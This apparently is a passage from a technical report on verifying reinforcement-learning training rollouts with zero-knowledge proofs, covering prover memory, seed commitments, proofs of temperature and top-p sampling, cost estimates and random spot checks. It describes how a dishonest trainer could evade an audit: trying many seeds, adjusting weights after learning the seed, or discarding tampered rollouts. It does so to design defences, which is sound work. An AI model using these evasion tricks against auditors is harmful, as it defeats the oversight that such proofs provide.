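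The prover can keep only the activations between layers and recompute the inside of each layer when the proof reaches it, instead of holding all of this at once. For the same rollout, those activations take about 4.4 GB at four bytes per number. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve also streams the weights through the graphics processor in segments the size of one layer, so a single 80 GB processor is enough for a model with 400 billion parameters, with about 290 GB of ordinary memory in the host machine. Even so, Razzaq notes that batches of 64 requests are unreliable on an 80 GB processor.

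FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request is too short for most reasoning rollouts. A trainer could split a longer text into chunks and commit to the keys and values at the end of each chunk so the next one can refer to them. This is a compromise between per-token and transcript proofs. A rollout of 8,192 tokens would be split into eight chunks instead of needing 8,192 separate proofs. The attention work stays the same, but the prover incurs the fixed overhead for each chunk unless it can prove several chunks together.

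Using more machines shortens the wait for a proof. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute by distributing DeepProve's work across machines, which also reduces the memory each one needs. Their abstract doesn't name the model or give the number of machines, so little can be inferred about the total computation. For a training batch, the simplest division is to give each machine different rollouts, because the rollouts are independent. A single proof must be divided when its rollout is too large for one machine or would delay the whole batch.

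Wang's NanoZK divides the proving work by layer. If proving every layer is impractical, it proposes proving only the layers that matter most, chosen with Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's output is to its weights. This would be unsafe for rollouts if the trainer knew beforehand which layers it could skip. The trainer could replace an unproved layer's output with any activations it chose, and the remaining layers, though computed correctly, would produce false logits.

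## Proving that each token was drawn with honest randomness

A transcript proof rules out all but one text only if the trainer cannot influence the random numbers. A trainer that can choose them can pick any text the model might plausibly write, and the proof will still pass. The audit therefore needs rules for the seed, and the proof has to cover the step from logits to token.

### Trying seeds until one gives the right text

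A trainer that may use any seed can generate rollouts from many seeds and keep the first one with a property it wants, such as a right answer that also praises a particular company. If honest rollouts have that property with probability q, this takes 1/q tries on average. For a property that appears in one rollout out of 20, the average is 20 tries, and 59 tries give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rollout the trainer keeps is a genuine sample from the committed model, so the proof doesn't reveal that the trainer discarded the others.

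Retries take far less computation if the trainer wants a specific text. It can run the model over that text once to find the interval each random number must fall in. Testing a seed then requires only hashing. For example, if a text has 263 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰, so the trainer must try about a trillion seeds. A wrong seed fails after ten hashes on average, so a chip that computes ten billion hashes a second would find a working seed in about 18 minutes. A person could have written the text, and it may be only the opening of a rollout that the model then continues. For 1,000 such tokens, the search would take about 2¹⁵² seeds, which is too many to test.

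Using a single seed for the whole batch makes some of these searches harder. If a trainer wants each of eight rollouts to have a property that occurs with probability 0.1, and can choose a separate seed for each, it needs about 80 tries. If all eight rollouts depend on one seed, the trainer has to find a seed that gives every rollout the property, which takes about 100 million tries. But a shared seed doesn't make the search harder if the trainer cares about only one rollout.

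### Fixing the weights before the seed

The trainer must not learn the seed while it can still change the weights. In the earlier example "Is 91 prime?", the model answers "Yes" if the random number is between 0 and 0.65, and "No" if it is between 0.65 and 0.95. A random number of 0.66 therefore gives "No". A trainer that knows this number in advance can raise the logit of "Yes" by 0.045, which extends the range for "Yes" to just past 0.66 and changes the answer. Such a small shift could easily pass as part of an ordinary update.

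The trainer can even change a few weights at random, without working out the effect in advance. This moves all the boundaries slightly and will probably change at least one token in a long rollout. The text after that token is then new, so every small change to the weights gives the trainer another try.

The trainer also has to fix the order of the prompts, because a batch of 16 can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways, and each arrangement pairs the prompts with different random numbers. The trainer should therefore commit to the weights, the ordered prompt list and the sampling settings before it learns the seed.

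Solberg ties the seed to all of these with a standard hash function:

seed = SHA-256(label, client's random value, commitment to the weights, hash of the prompts, decoding settings)

A different commitment gives an unrelated seed. Without the client's random value, the company could compute the hash for as many versions of the weights as it liked. A training audit should also include the step number, so that the trainer cannot use the same random value for two updates.

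Each token's random number is 30 bits of a second hash, computed from the seed and the numbers that identify the token's place in the batch.

### Where the random value comes from

The simplest source of randomness is the auditor, which sends the trainer 256 random bits after receiving the commitments for a step. The auditor has to be reachable at every update, but the exchange takes little time, and an auditor that does not know the weights cannot steer the rollouts.

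The trainer could still generate the batch, dislike it, and claim that something broke. For commercial services, Solberg suggests counting refusals for each prompt, or releasing the random value only after the company has committed to answering. A training auditor can be stricter, because exact integer arithmetic lets a trainer who loses a batch in a crash regenerate the same rollouts from the same seed. The trainer therefore never has a good reason to ask for a second seed for that step.

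A **randomness beacon** is a public service that publishes a signed random value at fixed times. The trainer commits first, then uses the next value published. This method suits two states that do not trust each other's auditors, provided both trust the beacon. The method also needs a public log to show that the commitment came before the random value. The log must accept only one commitment per step, or the trainer could register a thousand slightly different models, wait for the value, and continue with whichever gave the best rollouts. If a beacon publishes every 30 seconds, the average wait is 15 seconds, or about 5% of the 310-second training step in *RollVerify*.

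A **verifiable random function** works like a hash with a secret key. Only the key's owner can compute the output, but the owner can prove to others that it is correct. Each combination of key and input has only one valid output. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) uses such a function to supply the random numbers for sampling with temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens). The method reserves a numbered value for every position up to the length limit and leaves the remaining values unused if the text ends early.

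If the seed for step k is this function's output on k, the trainer cannot substitute another seed. However, the trainer can compute every seed before the run begins and try many keys before registering one. The function is useful for hiding the random numbers from the auditor, but its input should still include a value the trainer could not have predicted.

Song also derives the sampling noise from a secret key, a random value from the client, and a random value from the provider. The provider could try many values, an attack that Song explicitly leaves out of scope. That may be reasonable for a company that sells answers, because the attack saves it no computing power. In a training audit, the trainer should not supply any of the random values.

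The trainer could also compute the seed as a **hash of earlier commitments**, without an outside party, but this is hardly better than letting it choose the seed freely. It can't pick the hash directly, but it can change the input and try again. Changing the last bit of one of seven billion weights gives a new seed and almost the same model. With Hyrax commitments, the trainer doesn't have to change the weights, because each row's commitment includes a secret random multiple of the point h. Adding h once more gives a different commitment to the same weights, so each new try takes one curve addition and a few hashes.

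To close this loophole, the trainer would have to derive the secret multiples from a key fixed before the run and prove every weight update exactly. The previous weights and rollouts would then fully determine each new set of weights, so one outside random value at the start would be enough for the whole run. Since no published system proves a GRPO update, a trainer currently needs a fresh outside value at every step.

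### Turning logits into a token

Solberg defines temperature sampling entirely in whole numbers. To prove one draw, the prover goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the largest logit and subtracts every other logit from it.
2. It looks up each difference d in a table that gives the weight 4,096 · exp(−d/T), rounded to a whole number.
3. It uses sumcheck to prove three totals: Z, the weight of the whole vocabulary; A, the weight of all tokens listed before the chosen one; and P, the weight of the chosen token.
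4. It takes the random number u, a whole number below 2³⁰, computes w = uZ / 2³⁰ rounded down, and proves that A ≤ w < A + P.

The temperature is built into the table, so dividing by it takes no extra work. The prover does not have to divide the weights by their total, because step 4 scales the random number up to Z instead. The prover cannot lie about the largest logit, because if some other logit were larger, its difference would be negative, and the table has no entry for negative numbers.

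With the four tokens from the start (logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0) at temperature 1, the weights are 4,096, 1,297, 914 and 124, which add up to 6,431. A random number equivalent to 0.7 gives w = 4,501. Token B covers the whole numbers from 4,096 to 5,392, so B is the right choice. To prove it, the prover shows that two differences are not negative:

w − A = 4,501 − 4,096 = 405

A + P − 1 − w = 5,393 − 1 − 4,501 = 891

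If the trainer claimed token A instead, the second difference would be 4,096 − 1 − 4,501 = −406. In Solberg's field, which has about 2.13 billion elements, −406 equals 2,130,706,027. The range check accepts only numbers below 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so it rejects the false claim.

The product uZ can reach 2⁶⁰, far too large for this field. The prover therefore splits the numbers into 10-bit pieces and proves a long multiplication with carries. The multiplication and the final comparison take 21 committed values and 18 range lookups per token, in addition to one committed weight and one lookup for each vocabulary entry.

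The small field also explains why the weights are so coarse. The sum of 152,064 weights, each up to 4,096, must stay below the size of the field. Song works in a field with about 2⁶⁴ elements and scales the largest weight to 2⁴⁰, so even a token one two-trillionth as likely as the top one can be drawn. Whatever the scale, the training update should compute its probabilities from the same rounded weights, since these define the policy that generated the rollout.

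A training audit would need one change to Solberg's method. In Sable the tokens are public, so the verifier can work out which vocabulary entries come before the chosen one. If the tokens are hidden, the prover could commit to the binary digits of the token's number, which takes 18 digits for a vocabulary of this size. Sable already uses this technique for the position of the largest logit.

The random numbers can stay public because they reveal nothing about a hidden text by themselves. The verifier can then compute the hashes outside the proof. Song instead keeps the key secret, so the proof has to include the hashing, which takes 298 calls to the hash's core function for each token checked.

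### Top-p without sorting

Top-p normally requires a sort, which can be proved. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) does this for ZK-DeepSeek, a version of DeepSeek-V3. The prover supplies a sorted list and shows that each entry is at least as large as the previous one. To show that the list contains the same values as the original, the prover compares the product of (z − a) over all values a in each list, at a random point z. For top-p, however, the prover would have to commit to a second copy of the whole vocabulary's weights and keep track of which token each weight belongs to.

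The prover can avoid sorting by supplying a threshold θ and proving two facts:

- the tokens with probability θ or more total at least p
- the tokens with probability strictly greater than θ total less than p

Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, and p is 0.8. Only one threshold satisfies both conditions:

| Threshold | Total at or above it | Total strictly above it | Result |
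|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | fails: keeps too little |
| 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.75 | passes |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.87 | fails: matches no token |
| 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 | fails: keeps too much |

The sampler therefore keeps three tokens with a total probability of 0.87. If the random number is 0.90, the sampler multiplies it by 0.87 to get 0.783. The third token covers 0.75 to 0.87, so the sampler draws it. Without top-p, 0.90 would fall between 0.87 and 0.95, and the sampler would draw the fourth token.

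In the proof, each vocabulary entry gets one bit for whether it is at or above the threshold and another for whether it is strictly above. A range lookup checks each bit, and sumcheck adds up the marked weights, so top-p adds about two lookups per vocabulary entry. The draw then works as before, with the total weight of the kept entries in place of Z.

The relation also needs a rule for ties. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, and p is again 0.8. Two tokens are tied at the threshold of 0.15. If the rule keeps every tied token, all four remain, and a random number of 0.90 selects the fourth. If the rule keeps only as many as necessary, starting with the token listed first, three remain with a total of 0.85, and the random number scales to 0.765, which selects the third. Ties are common with rounded weights, especially among the many unlikely tokens. Either rule works,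 as long as the generation software uses the same one.

Song keeps all tied tokens and gives an equivalent test for individual tokens, which keeps a token if the strictly more likely ones have a total probability less than p. A machine-checked proof confirms that the two definitions agree. Song also added the full sampling rule to vLLM, where it took 0.11 to 0.31 milliseconds per generation step and reduced throughput by 3.8% to 7.2% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card.

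Solberg's system has no top-p, but it uses a threshold to prove which experts a model selected. Experts are small sub-networks, and some models contain many of them but use only a few for each token. To prove that the model picked the k highest-scoring experts, the prover supplies the lowest selected score as the threshold and breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered expert. The same construction could be used for top-k sampling.

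### Gumbel-max sampling

Not all generation software uses a cumulative sum. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Ollama and Hugging Face's library do, but vLLM uses the Gumbel-max trick. This method gives every token i its own random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, computes

score = ln pᵢ − ln(−ln uᵢ)

and picks the token with the highest score. For example, suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and a random number of 0.3, and token B has a probability of 0.4 and a random number of 0.6. A scores −0.70 and B scores −0.24, so the software picks B. Over many draws, A still wins 60% of the time.

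Both methods sample tokens with the same probabilities, but they generally pick different tokens from the same seed. Honest rollouts from one method would fail a proof written for the other, so the relation being proved has to specify the method.

Gumbel-max is attractive for a proof because the prover only has to show that one score is the highest. It doesn't need to sum over the vocabulary, except to apply top-p. The drawback is that each draw from Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary takes 32,000 random numbers instead of one, and the prover needs a lookup to convert each into noise. In an early design of Song's system, which combined this method with a sort for top-p, the prover had to commit to about 218 values per vocabulary entry for every token it checked.

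Song's current design groups the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens. It chooses a bucket by Gumbel-max, using one random value per bucket, then a token within the bucket by cumulative sum. This reduces the hashing inside the proof by a factor of about 56. The target is 13 to 24 committed values per vocabulary entry.

### Rounding near a boundary

If a random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny difference in the logits can change which one the software draws. In the four-token example, token A's interval ends at about 0.637, so a random number of 0.6371 selects B. Raising A's logit by 0.001 moves the boundary to about 0.6372, so the same random number selects A. The next forward pass reads a different token, and the rest of the rollout may differ greatly from the original. Rinberg and colleagues note that floating-point models often produce different outputs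 in repeated runs, even with the same seed.

A single cumulative sum is especially sensitive because an error in one token's weight moves the boundaries of every later token. Song compared draws from pairs of slightly different logits, using artificial data with 4,096 tokens. At the lowest noise level, the two draws agreed 95% of the time under Gumbel-max, 87% with buckets of 32 and 55% with a single cumulative sum. Song therefore uses buckets despite the extra work.

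A proof for a floating-point model has to accept any token that rounding could have produced, which gives a dishonest trainer some choice of tokens. In one of Song's tests, with top-p at 0.95 and errors of up to 0.1 in each logit, an average of 2.6 tokens passed the check at each position. A simpler check, with one pair of thresholds for the whole vocabulary, would have accepted 676. More precise logits narrow the choice. Song estimates that, at temperature 1, the uncertain band is 0.08 to 0.24 wide if the software computes logits in BF16 and about 0.0025 wide if it uses 32-bit numbers. Lower temperatures widen the band. Even a choice at a few positions in a 1,000-token rollout would let the trainer pick from several texts.

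With exact integer arithmetic, only one token can pass, so the buckets are unnecessary and a single cumulative sum is better. The lookup tables must also be identical on every machine, so Solberg computes them in ordinary floating point, then recalculates every entry close to a rounding boundary with 60 digits.

### How much work the draw adds

The draw needs a lookup for every vocabulary entry at every generated position, while attention needs one for every pair of positions in every head of every layer. In symbols, for a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of n tokens, this is

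V × n for the draw, against layers × heads × n² for attention

The table below gives both counts for four models. It treats all positions as generated and counts one lookup per entry or score.

| Model | Vocabulary | Layers × heads | Text length | Draw | Attention | Draw as share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 12 × 12 | 512 | 26 million | 38 million | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32,000 | 40 × 40 | 2,048 | 66 million | 6.7 billion | 1.0% |
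| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151,936 | 48 × 32 | 2,048 | 311 million | 6.4 billion | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 152,064 | 64 × 40 | 8,192 | 1.2 billion | 172 billion | 0.7% |

A prover that skips the scores hidden by the causal mask does about half as much work for attention, which doubles the shares in the last column. For GPT-2 at 512 tokens, the draw would then need more lookups than attention. Wang and colleagues tested zkAgent with this model and length, so tests of that size would exaggerate the relative work of sampling in a large model.

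The share equals V divided by layers × heads × n, so the draw matters most for small models with large vocabularies and short texts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the draw and attention need the same number of lookups at only 59 tokens. The share stops falling with length if attention covers only a window of recent tokens. For example, with 48 layers of 16 heads, a window of 1,024 tokens in every layer and a vocabulary of 262,000, the draw would need about a third as many lookups as attention.

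Solberg's total for a complete proof of a 16,384-token text in Qwen2.5-32B is about 700 billion lookups. Looking up one exponential for every vocabulary entry at every position takes 2.5 billion, or less than 0.4% of that total. Adding top-p would roughly triple that share, to about 1%.

Proving greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, takes only slightly less work than proving random sampling. To prove that a token has the highest logit, Solberg's prover has to compare it with the rest of the vocabulary, which also takes one lookup per entry. Random sampling replaces these comparisons with exponentials and adds the committed weights and a few dozen values per token. This extra work is not a good reason to leave sampling out of a proof system.

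### What published systems cover

Most published systems nevertheless stop short of the random draw:

| System | Decoding that it proves |
|---|---|
| zkLLM | none |
| ZK-DeepSeek (Wang) | top-k selection of experts, but no random draw among the listed components |
| DeepProve (Gailly and colleagues) | greedy |
| FlashProve | one greedy token by default, with an optional looser test for every token |
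| zkAgent (Wang and colleagues) | "decoding", with no mention of random sampling in the abstract |
| Sable (Solberg) | greedy, or temperature sampling from a seed, for every token |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | temperature and top-p sampling from a keyed seed, for randomly chosen tokens and with a tolerance for rounding |

Only the last two prove seeded random sampling, and neither is ready for a training audit. FlashProve-Next is the only one that supports top-p, and its prover has run the sampling rule over a full vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. But it checks only some tokens, accepts more than one choice near a boundary, and lets the provider try different random values.

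Sable is closer to what an audit needs. It checks every token exactly, and its seed depends on a value from the verifier. Its lack of top-p is a minor problem because most of the training software described earlier does not use top-p by default. Secrecy is the larger problem because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs of the same model would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. A trainer who wants to keep the weights secret would need a zero-knowledge version, which Solberg plans but has not built.

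## Adding up the cost for a training run

A trainer can estimate the proving cost of a whole run by multiplication:

proving time = U × (B × G × n × s + c)

U is the number of updates, B the number of prompts per update, G the number of rollouts per prompt, n the number of tokens per rollout, s the proving time per token, and c the time to commit to one policy version. The count has to include rollouts that the trainer discards. Including them would have increased the total time for Mellum 2 by half.

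Each value of s applies to only one combination of model, prover, hardware type and text length. The formula also covers only the rollouts, so proving the weight updates would add to the total.

### A model with 13 billion parameters

Take Llama-2-13B and a batch of the same shape as Mellum 2's, with 256 prompts and 16 rollouts each. If all 4,096 rollouts reach 8,192 tokens, one update uses about 33.6 million tokens. Sun and colleagues needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one A100, an average of 0.39 seconds per token. At that rate, the rollouts for one update take

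33.6 million × 0.39 s ≈ 13.2 million s ≈ 3,650 A100-hours

With 1,000 A100s, proving would take more than three and a half hours per update, or 46 days for 300 updates. The commitment to the weights adds only 986 seconds, about a quarter of an A100-hour. If the trainer instead made a separate 803-second proof for every token, each update would take about 7.5 million A100-hours.

The figure of 3,650 hours is optimistic because a text of 8,192 tokens has four times as many tokens as one of 2,048, but 16 times as many attention scores. If attention took all the proving time, the total would be four times as high, at 14,600 hours, so the real figure lies somewhere between the two. The estimate also leaves out the draw of each token, but this matters less because the draw needs well under 1% as many lookups as attention at this length.

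Solberg's newer prover, Sable, is much faster. On one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory, it proved four texts of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 253 seconds and one text of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Fitting the earlier formula, with its fixed, linear and quadratic terms, to these timings and a third one gives about 301 seconds for two texts of 8,192 tokens. The table applies these times to a batch of 4,096 rollouts, at Solberg's quoted rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour.

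| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts per proof | Time per proof | GPU-hours per update | Price per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 253 s | 72 | $180 |
| 8,192 | 2 | about 301 s | 171 | $430 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 398 s | 452 | $1,130 |

For rollouts of 8,192 tokens, 300 updates would cost about $130,000. Llama-2-13B has 40% as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B and 63% as many attention heads, so it might take about 80 GPU-hours per update instead of 171. That is about 1/45 of the estimate based on Sun and colleagues' timings. Part of the gain comes from the newer processor, which has 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 and a higher clock speed. Sable's proofs also do not hide the weights, and hiding them would take longer.

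The auditor must also receive and check the proofs. Solberg's proofs for 16,384 tokens are 239 to 346 MiB each and take 27 to 40 seconds to check on one processor core. For an update with 2,048 such proofs, the auditor would receive between 480 and 690 GiB of data and need 15 to 23 core-hours to check it. Solberg plans to compress the proofs by proving that the verifier would accept them, but has built only part of that system.

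### How the bill changes with length and model size

Doubling the length of every rollout from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens multiplies the cost by 2.4, and doubling it again to 16,384 multiplies the cost by 2.6. When Solberg tried a text of 32,000 tokens, the prover exceeded the GPU's 96 GB of memory, so rollouts that long would need a GPU with more memory or a way to split the proof.

GPU time falls more slowly than parameter count as models get smaller. At Sun and colleagues' rates, the same batch would take about 1,000 A100-hours per update for OPT-1.3B and 340 for OPT-125M, which has about a tenth of the parameters.

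Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but proving time does not fall in proportion, for a similar reason. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as Qwen2.5-32B. In Solberg's tests, its proofs took 67% to 92% as long as Qwen2.5-32B's. The proof skips the experts that a token does not use, but it still covers attention and binds all 30.5 billion weights. The number of attention heads also affects proving time. Qwen3-32B has 64 per layer, compared with 40 in Qwen2.5-32B, and its proofs took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long, although some of that gap remains unexplained.

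Prover speed has the simplest effect, since a prover that is twice as fast halves everything except the commitments.

### A small run with a known price

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) describe a real training run in enough detail for a cost comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each update used 64 questions, with five rollouts per question. A full run of 312 updates covered 19,968 questions once and cost $120 to $140 in rented compute. It ran on four RTX PRO 6000s, the type of GPU that Solberg used. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $120 to $140 would buy 48 to 56 GPU-hours.

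The run produced 99,840 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each, for a maximum of 818 million tokens. In one full run, which rewarded answers for sharing words with the correct one, the average rollout fell from 6,435 tokens at the start to 3,694 at the end. Assuming a steady decline, the total was about 506 million tokens.

The choice of reward therefore affects how long proving takes. When Jayadas and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, rollouts still averaged 6,031 tokens at the end of the run. Proving the last update of that run would take at least 1.6 times as long as in the other run, and the resulting model was also the less accurate of the two.

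There are no published proving times for Qwen3.5. According to Verma, the model combines ordinary attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The provers described so far are designed for ordinary attention, so the estimates below treat Qwen3.5 as a standard transformer of the same size.

| Basis for the estimate | Time per token | GPU-hours for the run | Price at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
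| Training itself | – | 48–56 | $120–140 |
| zkLLM, between OPT-350M and OPT-1.3B | 0.08 s | 11,200 (A100) | – |
| Sable, time per parameter as for Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0006 s | 84 | $210 |
| Sable, time per active parameter as for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.005 s | 705 | $1,760 |

With zkLLM, proving would take at least 200 times as many GPU-hours as training. With Sable, it would cost 1.5 to 15 times as much as training. The upper end is more plausible, because small models take more proving time per parameter. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, OPT-1.3B took three times as long per parameter as OPT-13B. In a model this small, a large vocabulary would also make the token draw a bigger share of the work.

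A research group could afford even $1,760 to prove one run, but a group that runs dozens of experiments could not afford that for each one. Jayadas and colleagues trained nine models to compare three rewards. Proving all nine runs at that rate could have cost around $12,000, allowing for the runs that stopped early.

### Proving speed against generation speed

Developers usually compare proving time with the time the model takes to read a prompt, which overstates the relative overhead of proving rollouts. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the reading time of an ordinary deployment on eight H100s, and Pogorelec gives a range of 70 to 95. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50 relative to an engine that runs the same integer model, and about 90 relative to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. But each of Solberg's texts had only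 16 generated tokens, and the rest were prompt tokens, which the hardware can process in parallel.

Most of a rollout is generated text, which takes much longer per token. Solberg also measured generation speed in November 2026, on the same GPU that made the proofs. The engine produced 512 tokens after a 4,096-token prompt. The last column gives the speed of proving four 4,096-token texts together.

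| Model | Generating one text | Generating 32 texts at once | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6 tokens/s | 412 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.0 tokens/s | 131 tokens/s | 90 tokens/s |

Proving a single text is faster than generating it. But trainers generate many rollouts at once, so the middle column is the relevant one. For Qwen3-32B, proving takes about 12 times as long as generating. A million tokens cost about $1.70 to generate and $20 to prove.

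For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the factor is only 1.5, but slow generation makes the prover look better by comparison. Solberg explains that the integer engine handles this model's experts inefficiently when it generates one token at a time. Better generation software or larger batches would raise the factor again. However, a trainer who wants exact proofs has to generate with integer arithmetic, and so would get the speed of today's integer software.

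Proving would therefore need to be 12 times faster to match the compute used for generation with Qwen3-32B. For Llama-2-13B with zkLLM, it would need to be closer to 400 times faster, assuming that a model 2.5 times smaller generates 2.5 times faster. Even with these speed-ups, proving would add 50% to 90% to the compute for the run, because generation takes between half and nine-tenths of a training step.

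Better engineering of the same design probably cannot yield a 12-fold improvement. Before building the prover, Solberg used the hardware's speed to estimate how long each proof should take. The actual proofs of Qwen2.5-32B took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as the central estimate, so removing every inefficiency would speed them up by about that factor. Some of the largest steps already use more than 80% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. The rest of the improvement would have to come from new proof methods, new hardware or proving only some of the rollouts.

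### Sharing the forward pass with the update

A full audit also needs a proof of every weight update. At the rate that *zkLLMPoT* cites for Kaizen, proving 300 updates would take more than three days even for a small image classifier.

Part of this work duplicates the proof of the rollouts, because the update needs a forward pass over the same tokens. If both passes use the same weights, tokens and arithmetic, the trainer can prove the forward pass once, commit to its activations, and use that commitment in both proofs.

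Suppose proving the forward pass takes one unit of work and proving the backward pass takes two, which is roughly the ratio of their arithmetic. Proving the rollouts and the update separately takes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 units, while sharing the forward pass reduces the total to 3, a saving of 25%. If the backward pass took only one unit, the saving would be a third. The real ratio for a full GRPO update is unknown. *VeriLoRA (2025)*, which describes the zkLoRA system for training adapters, divides the work into a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. Proving all three took between 122 seconds for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, and sharing the forward pass could save at most part of that time.

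Sharing fails in several common situations:

- **Older weights.** In asynchronous training, version 41 may have generated a rollout that the trainer uses to update version 43. The rollout proof needs the logits of version 41 and the update needs those of version 43, so the trainer has to prove both passes.
- **Several updates per batch.** Some trainers split a batch into parts and change the weights after each one. Only the first part still has the weights that generated it.
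- **Different arithmetic.** The usual small disagreements between training and generation software can become large with an exact integer model. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different most likely token from the ordinary BF16 model at 13.7% of positions. A trainer who generates with one and trains with the other needs two forward proofs.

Another problem with using the integer model for both passes is that rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass would compute gradients of zero. The trainer can keep the integer activations and use the slope of the original smooth function instead, but the relation for the update must then specify that substitution.

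There may also be a second forward pass that cannot be shared. Jayadas and colleagues add a small penalty when the policy moves away from the model they started with, which requires running that frozen starting model over every rollout. Its weights differ from the policy's after the first update, so a full proof would need a separate forward pass for it, cancelling the computation saved by sharing the first. Dropping the penalty would remove the extra pass but change the training method.

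### Total work and delay

Training does not have to pause for the 171 GPU-hours it takes to prove each update. Song's system for commercial services answers at normal speed and generates the proof in the background after the response is complete. A trainer can likewise continue with the next update while other machines work on the proofs.

Once the trainer has committed to the weights, prompts and tokens, the proofs are largely independent of each other, so the proof for update 200 can start before the proof for update 199 is finished. In the 8,192-token example, each update needs 2,048 proofs of about five minutes each. That takes about 171 GPU-hours per update, whether one GPU runs the proofs in a week or 2,048 GPUs run them in five minutes.

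Proving layers separately, as in Wang's NanoZK, can divide the work further, but the speedup depends on the hardware. On a single CPU, parallel workers made the proof only 2.66 times faster because they competed for the same cache.

The trainer cannot delay the commitments, because it must commit to the weights and prompts before it learns the seed, and to the tokens before it uses them in an update. The 33.6 million tokens take up 134 MB at four bytes each, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second. Committing to the weights takes longer, but newer systems do it faster than zkLLM. According to Solberg, FlashProve took 2,324 seconds to commit to a model with 400.7 billion parameters, or about 6 seconds per billion, against 76 for zkLLM. At FlashProve's rate, a 13-billion-parameter model would take 75 seconds on one GPU, and less if the training cluster shares the work.

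With exact integer arithmetic, the trainer can save just the weights and tokens and recompute the activations when it makes the proof. With floating-point arithmetic, a later run may not reproduce the activations, so the trainer has to record them during the original computation. Anchuri and colleagues committed to all the intermediate values of a forward pass in 5.8 milliseconds, which suggests that hashing would not slow training much. Storage is a harder problem, because keeping one list of activations per token and layer for Llama-2-13B, at two bytes per number, would take 13.7 TB for each update.

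A backlog builds up if the trainer has too few machines for proving. If proofs need ten times as many GPU-hours as training, a cluster that trains for one week would take another ten weeks to prove the run. A company may not want to wait that long before releasing the model, and an auditor may not want to approve the release without the proofs. One compromise is to let training continue but forbid release until the last proof has passed.

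Honest mistakes also do more damage when proofs are late. If a memory error changes one token at update 41, the proof will fail, but by then the trainer may have built hundreds of later versions of the model on that update. Running the integer model over each finished rollout before the update would catch most such errors. This check takes a small fraction of the computation a proof needs, and the trainer can still regenerate the damaged rollout from the same seed.

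## Proving only a random selection of rollouts

If proving every rollout is impractical, a trainer can prove a few that the auditor picks at random. These spot checks cannot establish for certain whether the other rollouts are genuine, but the trainer risks being caught with every false rollout because it cannot predict which ones the auditor will pick. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, prove only randomly sampled parts of a training run.

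### Committing first and drawing afterwards

For each update, the procedure has four steps:

1. The trainer commits to the weights, prompts and settings, receives the seed, and generates all B × G rollouts.
2. It commits to the tokens of every rollout, numbered from 1 to B × G. A Merkle tree is convenient for this. It hashes the rollouts in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one short value remains. With 4,096 rollouts, 12 extra hashes are enough to show that a given rollout belongs to the tree.
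3. The auditor sends a fresh random value, which determines the numbers of the rollouts to check.
4. The trainer proves those rollouts in full, including the draw of every token and the stopping rule.

The random value in step 3 must be separate from the seed in step 1. If the auditor sent both together, the trainer would know which rollouts would go unchecked before generating them.

The auditor can also make the whole selection at the end of the run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the auditor choose a secret value before training, publish a commitment to it, and reveal it only after signing off the trainer's last commitment. The auditor then cannot change the selection later, and the trainer cannot put false data only where the auditor will not check. But the trainer has to keep the data behind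 every commitment until then, and a signed list of commitments does not show that it has done so. The auditor should therefore count any rollout that the trainer cannot produce as false, because otherwise the trainer could discard the ones it had tampered with to avoid detection.

### How many checks are enough

If a share f of the rollouts is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f. The probability that k independent checks all miss is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the auditor finds at least one false rollout with probability

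1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For a 99% chance of detection at f = 1%, k must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.99), or 459 after rounding up. Other combinations need these numbers of checks:

| Share of false rollouts | 90% chance | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

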